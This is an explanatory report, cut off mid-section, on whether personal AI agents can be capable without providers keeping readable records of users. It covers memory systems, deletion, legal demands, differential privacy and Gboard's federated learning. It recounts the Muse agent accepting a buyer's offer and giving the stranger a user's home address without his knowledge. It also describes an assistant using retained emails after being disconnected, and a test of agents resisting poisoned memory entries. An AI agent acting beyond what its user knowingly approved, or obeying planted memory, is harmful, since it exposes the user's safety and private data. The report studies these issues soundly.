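# Can capable personal AI agents work without a central record of their users' behavior?

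## What a personal agent needs to know and who could read it

A personal AI agent is a program that remembers one user and acts for that user by reading mail, booking tables, buying things and answering messages. Like a chatbot, it uses a large language model, but it runs in a loop and can take steps while its user is doing something else. Such agents reached ordinary consumers in 2026. Meta launched one called Muse in September, and OpenAI followed with a line it calls dots. Both run on the companies' own cloud computers. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, reports that agents perform better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about that user's friends, family and colleagues.

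Much of the information a personal agent uses is its memory, which is what it stores about a user and retrieves in later sessions. The provider (the company running the service) can usually read that memory. Whether the provider must be able to read it is an open question, and the answer depends on what the agent needs the information for.

### One ordinary request

Suppose a user types "move my dentist appointment and tell whoever is affected". The agent has to read the calendar to find the appointment and a new slot. People leave many commitments out of their calendars, so the agent will do better if it also knows some of the user's habits, such as taking a child to school on Tuesdays and never booking anything before nine. To reach the clinic, it searches the mailbox for the confirmation. That message may also give the reason for the visit, which affects how long it can be postponed, since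 a temporary crown probably can't wait six weeks the way a cleaning can.

The hard part is working out who is affected. It might be a colleague whose meeting collides with the new slot, or a sister who had offered a lift. Their addresses are in the contacts, but the offer of a lift exists only in a message thread. To carry out this nine-word request, the agent therefore needs information from the user's calendar, mail, messages and contacts, about the user's health and habits, and about the affairs of two other people who never agreed to its use.

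An agent without this information could still do the job by asking the user four or five questions. The difference between it and an agent that has the information is personalization quality, meaning how much better an assistant's answers or actions fit one user because it has that user's data, as measured by a stated test. The test might count how many such requests the agent completes correctly without asking anything.

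Handling the request also leaves a record. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office agent of roughly this type. It runs when an email or invitation arrives, deals with it, and saves the episode to memory as a summary, a set of facts or the verbatim text. It then tags the entry and links it to related ones. After a year, the memory would hold the crown, the school run, the sister and much more.

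### When memory becomes a dossier

A behavioral dossier is a lasting record of one person's habits, preferences, contacts and conversations that someone else can read. A record that fails any of these conditions is not a dossier. A calendar that only its owner can open has no other reader. A server that processes the dentist request and then discards everything has access to the data for a few seconds but keeps no record. Word counts pooled from a million keyboards may last for years, but they don't describe any one person.

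*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. In that discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that an agent may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, but that a government can obtain only what the company collects and keeps in a form that it can link to a particular user.

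The definition deliberately leaves out where the data is stored, because location doesn't determine who can read it. A company can store data on its servers that it has no key to, and an agent running on a home computer can send much of a user's mailbox to an outside company with every request. MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, that people run on their own hardware. The agent's files are then stored at home, but the language model it uses may still run elsewhere.

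### Who might misuse it

Of the parties who could read a user's data, the provider comes first because it already has access. *PromptPET* (2026) argues that the profiles behind personalization are easy to repurpose, as happened on earlier computing platforms, and that agents make this worse because they can't work unless users disclose information. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial agents, treats the platform itself as an adversary without assuming malice. The platform is meant to give personalized answers, but it may store things the user never meant it to keep, hold them where the user can't see them, and use them for something else.

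Advertisers are the obvious customers for other uses of the record, although they seldom need the record itself because they can pay the provider to pick the audience. Wang (2026) reports in *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for material on its advertising business and its handling of personal and health data. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing.

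Outsiders and staff can both gain access to a central store of user data, and Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, collect incidents of both kinds. In January 2025, security researchers found a database of the Chinese company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A breach at OmniGPT the next month exposed more than 34 million messages. Google's terms for its Gemini assistant allowed human reviewers to read and annotate conversations, and users who deleted their activity did not delete the conversations that reviewers had already handled.

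Courts and governments can legally force a company to hand over data that others would have to steal. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for content, meaning what users wrote and received rather than account details. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75 and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. The figure for the first half of 2026, on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, is 146. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they have grown about elevenfold in eighteen months. Private litigants can also request data, and OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers that it responds to valid civil requests as far as the law allows. Mireshghallah and Li note that in the *New York Times* lawsuit, a federal court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve even chats that users had deleted. Police can also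 try to identify a user from a known prompt. Abdalla describes a US child-safety case in which investigators asked OpenAI who had typed one.

Finally, the agent itself can expose a user's information without any thief, employee or court being involved. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He had clicked "always allow" and put his home address in a template for replies to buyers. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer the address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the stranger turned up late at night. Moving Robb's data to his own computer would not have helped, because Muse was allowed to use the address and gave it to the wrong person at the wrong time.

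### The tools

On-device inference means running the model on the user's own phone or computer. In the dentist case, the mailbox, the calendar and the reasoning all stay on the phone, and only the messages to the clinic and the sister leave it. But a phone has far less memory and power than a data center, so the model must be smaller, and smaller models tend to do worse on long tasks with many steps.

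A second approach splits the work between a small language model on the user's device (the local model) and a larger one on a company's servers (the cloud model). The local model might read the mailbox and send the cloud model only a scheduling problem, such as finding the best time for a 40-minute appointment given a list of free slots and two constraints. Mireshghallah and Li list such hybrid designs among the measures that work today, along with trimming data on the device before sending it. The approach depends on the local model leaving out the right details, and a small model may misjudge which those are.

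A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a server, designed so that the server's operator can't read its contents. The user's device encrypts the request so that only the enclave can open it. A large model inside the enclave produces the answer, which the enclave encrypts before sending it back. The user can't inspect the server, so the device checks a cryptographic proof, called attestation, of which software the server is running. This moves the user's trust to the maker of the chip and to whoever has examined the software. Participants in the discussion that Abdalla reports similarly said that the protection depends on how a company implements the technique.

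Federated learning trains one shared model on data from many devices while the raw data stays on them. A server sends the current model to, say, a thousand phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using its own data and returns only the adjustment. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model, and repeats the process. An adjustment can still carry traces of the text that produced it, so engineers often combine the method with encryption or noise. The resulting model is shared by all users and doesn't store a memory of each one, so it would make an agent better at rescheduling in general but wouldn't give it the details of a particular user's school run.

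Differential privacy supplies the noise and a way to say how much is enough. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system outputs. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, give the usual form of the definition:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the computation, which must include some randomness. It could be a count with noise added or the training of a whole model. D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. S is any set of results that M could produce, such as all counts above 500, and P is the probability, over M's random choices, that the result is in S. Epsilon (ε) sets the size of the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S. When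 δ is 0, adding or removing one record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure in the definition of differential privacy, and it should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. Karmitsa and colleagues point out that if δ is larger than 1/n, a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their full record can satisfy the definition.

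An old survey method illustrates ε. A surveyor asks people whether they have ever cheated in an exam, and each person flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheater says "yes" with probability 0.75 and a non-cheater with probability 0.25, a ratio of 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little, but if 40% of a large group says "yes", about 30% cheated, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

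Repeated use weakens the limit because the ε values of separate analyses of the same data add up, so ten analyses at 0.1 can total 1 (Near and Darais, 2023). Their paper, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, is the draft of a guide that the US standards agency NIST finalized in 2025. They regard an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases and note that many real deployments use values up to 20, where the protection is sometimes not meaningful.

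### Training and use

These tools protect data at different moments, and a guarantee about one moment does not cover the others. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes what a model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, from its context, the text it can access during the current interaction, and from what the application keeps for later. Talking to an assistant almost never changes the parameters. The application sends its saved notes to the model again with each message, and usually stores them in an ordinary searchable database under the user's name.

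If a provider trains its model with differential privacy at ε = 1, someone who probes the model can learn little about whether a given record was in the training data. That guarantee still holds when a user sends the model the dentist request, but it doesn't cover the confirmation email, which reaches the provider's server in readable form, including the mention of the crown. Near and Darais note that differential privacy also does not protect data while a company collects, stores and analyzes it, and that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee.

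An assistant that works entirely on a phone doesn't send the user's requests to anyone, but its maker may have trained it on other people's messages, and it may repeat a phone number from one of them. Mireshghallah and Li think this risk is overstated for the initial training on huge amounts of web text but real for later training, which often uses customers' conversations and goes over a smaller set of text more times. They also found that, of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0% with leakage through agents.

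During use, a model can leak a fact about its user without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by putting 15 random facts from one user's profile in the model's context while it works on unrelated tasks. The test measures whether an observer could tell from the output that a particular fact, such as a pregnancy, was among them.

### Three questions for any design

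The quality loss from a protection is the unprotected system's score minus the protected system's score on the same test. If an agent handles 82 of 100 rescheduling requests correctly with full access and 78 with names removed, the loss is 4 points. Calculating the loss requires both scores.

It's best to work out who can still read what separately for each reader and each item, because a design can hide the mailbox from the provider's staff but show them the time, length and destination of every request. Some disclosure is the purpose of the task, since the clinic has to learn that the patient wants another day.

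Limiting who can read the data does not automatically prevent every misuse of it. Enclaves may keep staff out yet do nothing to stop an agent from giving out an address. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a paper on long-term agent memory, warns that profiles of this kind could be used for surveillance, psychological profiling and targeted manipulation. Surveillance requires an outsider who can read the profile, but manipulation may not if the system that talks to the user has the profile.

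Leakage rates from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Jarin and colleagues report that Gemini had a 31.9% leakage rate when it wrote emails to an outside recipient. Mireshghallah and Li cite an earlier benchmark, ConfAIde, on which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. These figures don't show that Gemini leaks less, because the tests used different models, different private information and different definitions of a leak. The Gemini figure comes from a live product with an invented person's details in its memory, while ConfAIde tests whether models can judge what is appropriate to share.

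Losses measured on different tests can't simply be added either. If using a smaller model lowers the score on one test by 3 points and removing names lowers the score on another by 2, a system that does both may not lose 5 points on either. The loss may be smaller because the two changes spoil the same requests, or larger because each makes the other's errors worse. Equal losses can also mean different things. A fall from 95 to 93 raises the number of failures by 40%, from 5 in a hundred to 7, while a fall from 40 to 38 raises it by about 3%. Near and Darais warn that two privacy guarantees with the same ε may not be comparable either, because δ may differ or because one protects a single message and the other everything a person has typed.

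## Assistants that keep their memory on the company's servers

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude all store what they remember about a user on servers their providers run, in a form the providers' software can read. These are the assistants most people have, so they are the natural baseline for measuring quality loss.

### How a remark becomes a memory

An assistant's memory consists of the notes that its application saves and sends back to the model. The consumer companies describe only in outline how the application chooses and retrieves those notes, but Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe step by step the design of Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to their own assistants.

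Suppose a user moving a dentist appointment mentions that they can't do Tuesday mornings because of the school run. The software sends a language model that message and the reply to it, along with the ten preceding messages and a running summary of the conversation. The model returns the facts worth keeping, perhaps "takes a child to school on Tuesdays". The software then converts the fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the ten most similar stored facts. The model compares the new fact with those ten and chooses whether to add it, merge it into an existing fact, delete an old fact that it contradicts, or change nothing. When the user later asks for a haircut appointment, the software embeds that request too and copies the closest facts into the prompt, so the assistant can avoid Tuesday mornings without asking. The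 provider usually keeps the original conversation in the user's history as well, so it stores the remark twice.

The extraction step can also go wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy and base every later recommendation on that. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a company can have the same legal duties for its guesses about a user as for the user's own words.

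ChatGPT has moved from saving notes at users' request to writing them on its own. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of its memory, launched in April 2024, saved details during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats. A larger version, introduced in June 2026, also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

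ChatGPT's memory can draw on chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT looks through these sources only when doing so is likely to improve a response. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details, so it may not show them the whole record.

Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user is chatting, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual accounts. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. It does not save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Claude shares this memory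 with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, but only when Cowork runs in the cloud. Cowork sessions on the user's own computer have no memory, so customers who work locally have neither the record nor its benefits.

According to Rijo's survey of these products, *Agent memory* (2026), Gemini can store details that users ask it to keep and can refer to past chats. It can also read any Google services the user has connected, such as Gmail, Photos, Drive and Calendar. Muse similarly relies on users giving it data in exchange for help. TechRadar predicts in the headline of *I gave Muse access to my personal data* that personal agents "are probably going to change the world".

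### What the memory adds

In one OpenAI example of the benefit of memory, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long shopping guide and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash models, recommends one trigger, and warns that a single trigger probably won't work with both flashes. In another example, it plans a trip to Singapore around the user's love of wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and dislike of cramped solo seating. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how memory can help but not how often it does.

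LoCoMo, one of the most widely used tests of long-term memory, consists of ten conversations in which two people talk about their lives, each with about 600 turns spread over many sessions. Each conversation comes with some 200 questions, such as when one of the speakers went to a support group. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a project of Mozilla and the Quebec AI institute Mila, used LoCoMo and four other tests to compare five memory systems with an agent that had no memory, all running on the same language model. One of the five put as much of the recent history as would fit into the prompt, while the others selected what to retrieve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

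| Test | What the questions need | No memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Facts from earlier conversations | 0.7 | 74.2 | 93.8 |
| LongMemEval | Facts spread over many chats, some of which change | 6.8 | 51.0 | 73.2 |
| BEAM, longest setting tested | Details from histories of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) | 15.6 | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| STALE | Noticing that an old fact no longer holds | 10.6 | 36.4 | 69.8 |
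| Evo-Memory | Mathematics, science and software tasks | 80.4 | 80.0 | 81.8 |

The 93-point gap on LoCoMo is so large because nobody could answer its questions without having seen the conversations. It shows that the systems can store and find facts, but not that an assistant without memory is useless. On Evo-Memory, where the agent could in principle learn from earlier tasks, no memory system gained more than 1.4 points. How much memory helps a real person therefore depends on how many of their requests refer to the past, which none of these scores measure.

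Putting the full history into the prompt gave the best result on LoCoMo, but it used about 98,000 tokens per question, compared with about 1,200 for Mem0, and it fell behind once histories grew too long to fit. Selecting only parts of the history is therefore useful mostly for saving tokens and handling long histories. Mem0, which does this, scored 26% higher in relative terms than OpenAI's memory feature at the time.

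Such rankings depend heavily on who runs the test. Goel and colleagues measured 81.2% for Mem0 on the LoCoMo benchmark, while *Memori* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports 62.5%. That 19-point gap for the same product is larger than most of the quality losses anyone would want to measure. *Memori* also reports 82.0% for its own system and 87.5% for using the full history. *MemMachine* (2026), which presents another competitor, compares its own results with figures that rival developers had published.

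*OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's score on an internal OpenAI test of factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 memory system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. This compares two server-side memory systems, so it doesn't measure what a user would lose by switching memory off.

These tests mostly check whether an assistant can retrieve what someone stated outright. But people seldom tell a chatbot their preferences directly. An email they want polished, for example, may reveal in passing that they are vegetarian. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants can use such hints. It used GPT-5 to simulate 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences, scattered the clues through long histories, and asked questions with four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. It kept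 only questions that a model couldn't answer correctly without the history. Guessing would score 25%, and OpenAI's 2025 models scored 37–48%. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) still used it as the harder of its tests.

Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that match a stereotype of the user's background and 33.0% for those that contradict it, so the models were partly guessing from that background. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the models had to tell the user's preferences from somebody else's, as in the sponge-cake mistake.

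Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, brought no significant improvement. Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to read the history in eight chunks and rewrite a single memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each. Using only this memory, it chose the right answer 55.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the same model trained to read the whole history and 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Part of its lead over GPT-5-Chat must come from training on 18,000 questions of the same kind. Still, the result weakens the idea that good personalization requires a company to keep everything, since a model small enough to run on a laptop did about as well with short notes as with the full history.

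Those notes can still harm users. One memory the model wrote mentions a mild pollen allergy and explains what cooking means to the user. A thief or an investigator would find such a summary easier to use than the 32,000 tokens it condenses.

Anthropic's best-known figure for memory comes from a test of the notes an agent keeps on its own task, such as what it has already looked up, not of its knowledge of a person. Rijo reports that in September 2025 the company combined a memory tool with automatic clearing of old tool results and improved an agent's performance on an internal search test by 39% over a baseline. Clearing alone produced a 29% improvement, which leaves about ten percentage points for the memory tool. The tool doesn't require storage at Anthropic, because the developer's application holds the files.

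### Getting something deleted

A fact a user tells ChatGPT may be stored in a chat, a saved memory made from that chat, the memory summary, an uploaded file and a connected mailbox. Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the saved memory, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI tells users who want a fact gone to remove it everywhere it appears. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, and doesn't delete the source.

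OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days.

In Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removed its contribution to the memory within a day. In the current system, Anthropic explains, the memories remain and the user has to delete them one by one. With Gemini, removing an inferred memory can require finding and deleting the chats behind it. *I moved on but Gemini still can't forget my ex-girlfriend* (2026) describes searching for those chats by scrolling through a chronological log of everything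 the user ever told the assistant, which is nearly impossible for anyone who talks to it daily.

Disconnecting an assistant from a source doesn't delete what it has already copied. In August 2026 Claire Vo found that the assistant Instinct was still using emails although its connection to Google was off. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct had kept copies for later searches, and the last stored email dated from before the disconnection. The assistant was using these copies without accessing the mailbox.

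In autumn 2026 an investigation reportedly found that the "Forget" function of a personal agent hides messages from the user without erasing them. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from Mila and Mozilla, reports this but names neither the agent nor the investigators, so the finding is not established. It is plausible, though, because engineers often build deletion this way. Mila's own prototype, MilaMem, hides forgotten entries from search but keeps them in a raw log. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a network of relationships marks outdated ones as invalid but keeps them in the database so that it can still reason about the past.

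Goel and colleagues tested whether agents forget a fact when the user asks them to. In each of 100 scenarios, they checked that the agent knew the fact, had the user ask for its deletion, and then asked the same question again. MilaMem stopped revealing the fact in 47% of cases and the open-source system Letta in 19%. The other three systems never did. Requests to correct a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. Some of the complete failures reflect the setup, since Mem0 can delete a record by its identification number but the testers' connection to it didn't offer that function. A settings page with a delete button may well work better than a request in conversation. But the test is lenient, because it counts a fact as erased once the agent stops repeating it, even if a copy survives in a log.

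It may be easier not to store a fact in the first place, as Claude does with sensitive subjects by default. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem a filter, a language model that reads each new entry and drops whatever the user has forbidden, such as anything about health. Up to 100% of the forbidden facts could turn up again without the filter, and at most 15.6% with it. The filter also discarded 15.5% of the facts the user had allowed.

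### What others have done with the records

The May 2025 preservation order in the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, even for people who had nothing to do with the case. Gross (2026), in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, presents the order as a warning about everything people type into a chatbot. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, and its current policy again promises deletion within 30 days, but it kept the chats it had already set aside. The policy still has an exception for legal obligations, so another court could issue a similar order.

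Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company excludes some sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion. Meta's software must still process a conversation to recognize that it is about an illness, so the exclusion limits how the company uses the conversation but not its access to it. Meta has also begun to offer Incognito Chat, in which its servers process a query only to answer it and store nothing. The company can therefore run an assistant without keeping a record, but that assistant starts from scratch each time.

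OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It said it would match them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier advertisements, and that advertisers would not see the chats. The record would still help decide which advertisements the user sees, even if OpenAI kept its word and no outsider read it. Encrypting the record against thieves would not prevent that use.

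For personal accounts, OpenAI may also train its models on chats and remembered information unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. This setting is separate from the one for memory, so turning memory off doesn't stop the training.

At work, the employer may be able to read the record too. Anthropic says the owner of a company account can't open an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export data that includes them. The export also includes incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days.

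Both companies restrict memory for customers with the strictest legal duties. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in its healthcare product, excludes it from the contract that US law requires for handling patient records, and tells users not to enter patients' health information. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organizations with agreements under the US health privacy law HIPAA, to public-sector customers, or to customers with their own data-retention terms. A hospital can therefore buy a useful assistant that lacks the memory available to consumers.

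### The providers' case

There are good reasons to keep memory in one place. A user who tells Claude something on a phone finds it again in the browser and in a cloud task, and a user whose laptop is stolen doesn't lose years of context. Dreaming can process old chats while the user's devices are off, and OpenAI designed it for hundreds of millions of users over many years. A provider that can read conversations can look for fraud or threats in them, and OpenAI keeps the right to use limited context in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. Training on real conversations can also make the models better for everybody.

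Goel and colleagues make an argument that the companies could also use. They think one memory system should protect a user's information, because that information outlasts any single agent and several agents may share it. They also argue that an agent working on a task will use whatever helps and may follow instructions that an attacker has planted. Their tests support the point about attackers. When someone had inserted misleading entries into MilaMem's memory, the agent resisted their influence in 40% of cases, and in 85% when a language model screened each entry before storage.

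This is a case for a single guardian, though not necessarily one that belongs to the company. The screening model could run on the user's own computer. Syncing and recovery need a copy on a server, but the company doesn't need to be able to open it if the user's devices hold the key. But someone who loses every device and has no backup of the key loses the memory too. Dreaming is harder to separate from the provider, since software has to read the chats somewhere and phones have little computing power to spare. Detecting abuse across millions of accounts and training on customers' conversations depend most directly on readable text. A provider that could no longer read it would have to find other ways to do both or do less of them.

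## Google's keyboard: learning from millions of users without collecting their text

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word, corrects typing errors and sometimes offers to finish a sentence. Its models learn from what people type on their phones, mostly messages and searches, which don't read much like the web pages language models usually learn from. Google trains the models with federated learning, in which the phones do the training and the raw text stays on them. A company could instead store such text and train on it, as OpenAI may do with chats from personal accounts. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), the first proof of concept for federated learning dates from 2017 and the first formal differential privacy guarantees from 2022.

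### One round of training

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty language models for Gboard. Each model serves one language in one country and has 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, far fewer than the model behind a chatbot. Some predict the next word, and others re-rank the candidate words while the user is still typing.

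A phone can join a training round only while it is charging and on an unmetered network such as home WiFi. In each round, the server waits for at least 6,500 phones to train the current model on their users' typing and send back their updates. Each update, Δ, is the new parameters minus the old ones, a list of several million small changes.

Before sending the update, the phone clips it:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

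Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and C is the greatest length Google allows. For British English, C was 5. A phone whose update has length 8 multiplies every change by 5/8, while a phone whose update has length 3 sends it unchanged. One person's typing can then move the model by at most C in one round, however much they type or how unusual it is. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise could hide one phone's contribution.

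The server then adds up the updates. For two of the 2023 models, US English and Spanish in Spain, it used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the total. In a simplified version, every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks like noise on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. Xu and colleagues found that training was notably slower with secure aggregation.

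The simplest method is to add fresh, independent noise in every round, but its best privacy guarantees require the server to pick phones at random, so that an observer can't be sure who took part. Google can't do that because it has to use whichever phones are plugged in. It therefore uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow the regularized leader), an algorithm that doesn't depend on random selection.

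The current model is the first model plus the sum of all updates since, so DP-FTRL aims to keep that running total accurate. The server groups the rounds into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and draws noise once for each block. To get the total after seven rounds, it adds the block for rounds 1–4, the block for rounds 5–6 and round 7. That total contains three draws of noise instead of the seven that the simple method would add. After 1,000 rounds, it contains no more than ten. However, each draw has to be larger because each update belongs to several blocks. The noise is correlated from one round to the next because successive totals share most of their blocks.

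In the Gboard models, the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of 7 times C. With C = 5 that is 35, which falls to about 0.005 when the server divides the total by 6,500 phones. The method therefore needs many phones. Google found in tests that 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7 gave models of similar quality.

Finally, a timer on each phone makes it wait 48 to 144 hours before it is eligible to take part again, since every further contribution weakens the privacy guarantee for its owner. When Google lengthened the timer for Spanish in Spain from 24 hours to 144, the smallest gap between two contributions from the same phone grew from 313 rounds to 526, and the privacy loss fell by more than half. With about 4.2 million phones in Spain and 6,500 needed per round, no schedule can keep contributions more than about 647 rounds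 apart. In Portugal, with an estimated 0.83 million phones, the smallest gap was only 54 rounds, and some phones took part up to eight times. Google's largest population estimate is 16.6 million phones, for Brazil.

Training ran for several hundred to several thousand rounds. Google first pretrained each model on public web pages, which let it reach the same quality in about 1,000 fewer rounds. Fewer rounds on private text also meant less privacy loss.

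### From ρ to ε

Google states the privacy loss of these models as ρ, a number from a variant of differential privacy that keeps tighter accounts when a computation has many steps. As with ε, smaller is stronger. The 2023 models had values between 0.2 and 2. A simple formula gives an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The Spanish model that Google launched in February 2022, its first with a formal privacy guarantee, had ρ = 0.81. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03), or about 9.4. Xu and colleagues use a more exact method that gives somewhat lower values of ε, from 4.49 for the model with the strongest guarantee to 13.69 for the Portuguese one.

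An ε of 9.4 is far above the value of 1 or less that Near and Darais regard as strong. At 9.4, one phone's data can make a given result up to about 12,000 times as likely. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a million that a particular phone's text went into training. Leaving δ aside, the finished model could raise that to at most about one in 80. But an observer who started at one in a hundred could end up almost certain. These are upper limits for an observer who knows everybody else's data and sees every intermediate model. Someone who only has the keyboard app would probably learn far less, though the mathematics doesn't establish how much less.

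The guarantee covers everything on a phone, not just a single message, but someone who types on two phones gets less protection. The figure covers only one training run and leaves out the smaller runs Google used to choose settings. The ρ values of separate runs add up, so a British phone that contributed to both the next-word model (0.48) and the re-ranking model (0.89) has a total of 1.37, or an ε of about 12.6 by the formula above. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning what many people type, since that is the purpose of the training.

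The privacy guarantee also depends on Google doing what it has promised. The server adds the noise after the updates arrive, so ρ describes what people can learn from the model, not what the server can learn from the phones' updates.

### What the protection cost

Google compared the new models with their predecessors in live A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The table gives some results for next-word prediction. "Picked" is the change in the share of suggestions that users tapped, and "accuracy" is the change in how often a prediction matched the word the user entered.

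| Model | Compared with | Picked | Accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | Word-sequence counts | +8.28% | +12.49% | 0.48 |
| English, UK | Word-sequence counts | +3.26% | +7.72% | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Word-sequence counts | +3.99% | +7.82% | 1.86 |
| Spanish, Spain | Neural network, ρ = 0.81 | +0.29% | +0.48% | 0.35 |
| English, US | Neural network, no privacy guarantee | −0.39% | +0.11% | 1.31 |
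| English, US, with secure aggregation | Neural network, no privacy guarantee | −0.30% | +0.15% | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | Neural network, no privacy guarantee | +0.18% | +0.29% | 0.45 |
| English, India | Neural network, no privacy guarantee | +0.19% | +0.40% | 1.14 |

The large European gains came from replacing models that only counted how often short sequences of words occur. Almost any neural network would beat those models, so the gains don't show how much quality is lost to privacy protection. Only the last four rows compare a protected network with an unprotected one, and there the quality loss is close to zero. If, as seems likely, the older networks hadn't had the same public pretraining, these rows slightly understate the loss. The two US rows are the most encouraging, since ρ fell from 1.31 to 0.25 with no further loss of quality. The longer timer and the shorter training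 run account for much of that drop.

The re-ranking models did well too. In seven languages, users changed 0.72% to 1.99% fewer words and typed 0.32% to 0.80% faster.

### Reading words out of an update

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) shows why it matters what the server sees before it adds the noise. The two Trinity College Dublin researchers extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it on a public collection of American text messages to imitate a phone. They then tried to recover the messages from the model update alone.

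Recovering the words took almost no time. The last layer of the model has one adjustable number for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training on a sentence moves the numbers for the words in that sentence in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction, so subtracting the old model from the new one shows which words the user typed. For the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six numbers moved in the direction that marks a typed word, one for each word in the sentence.

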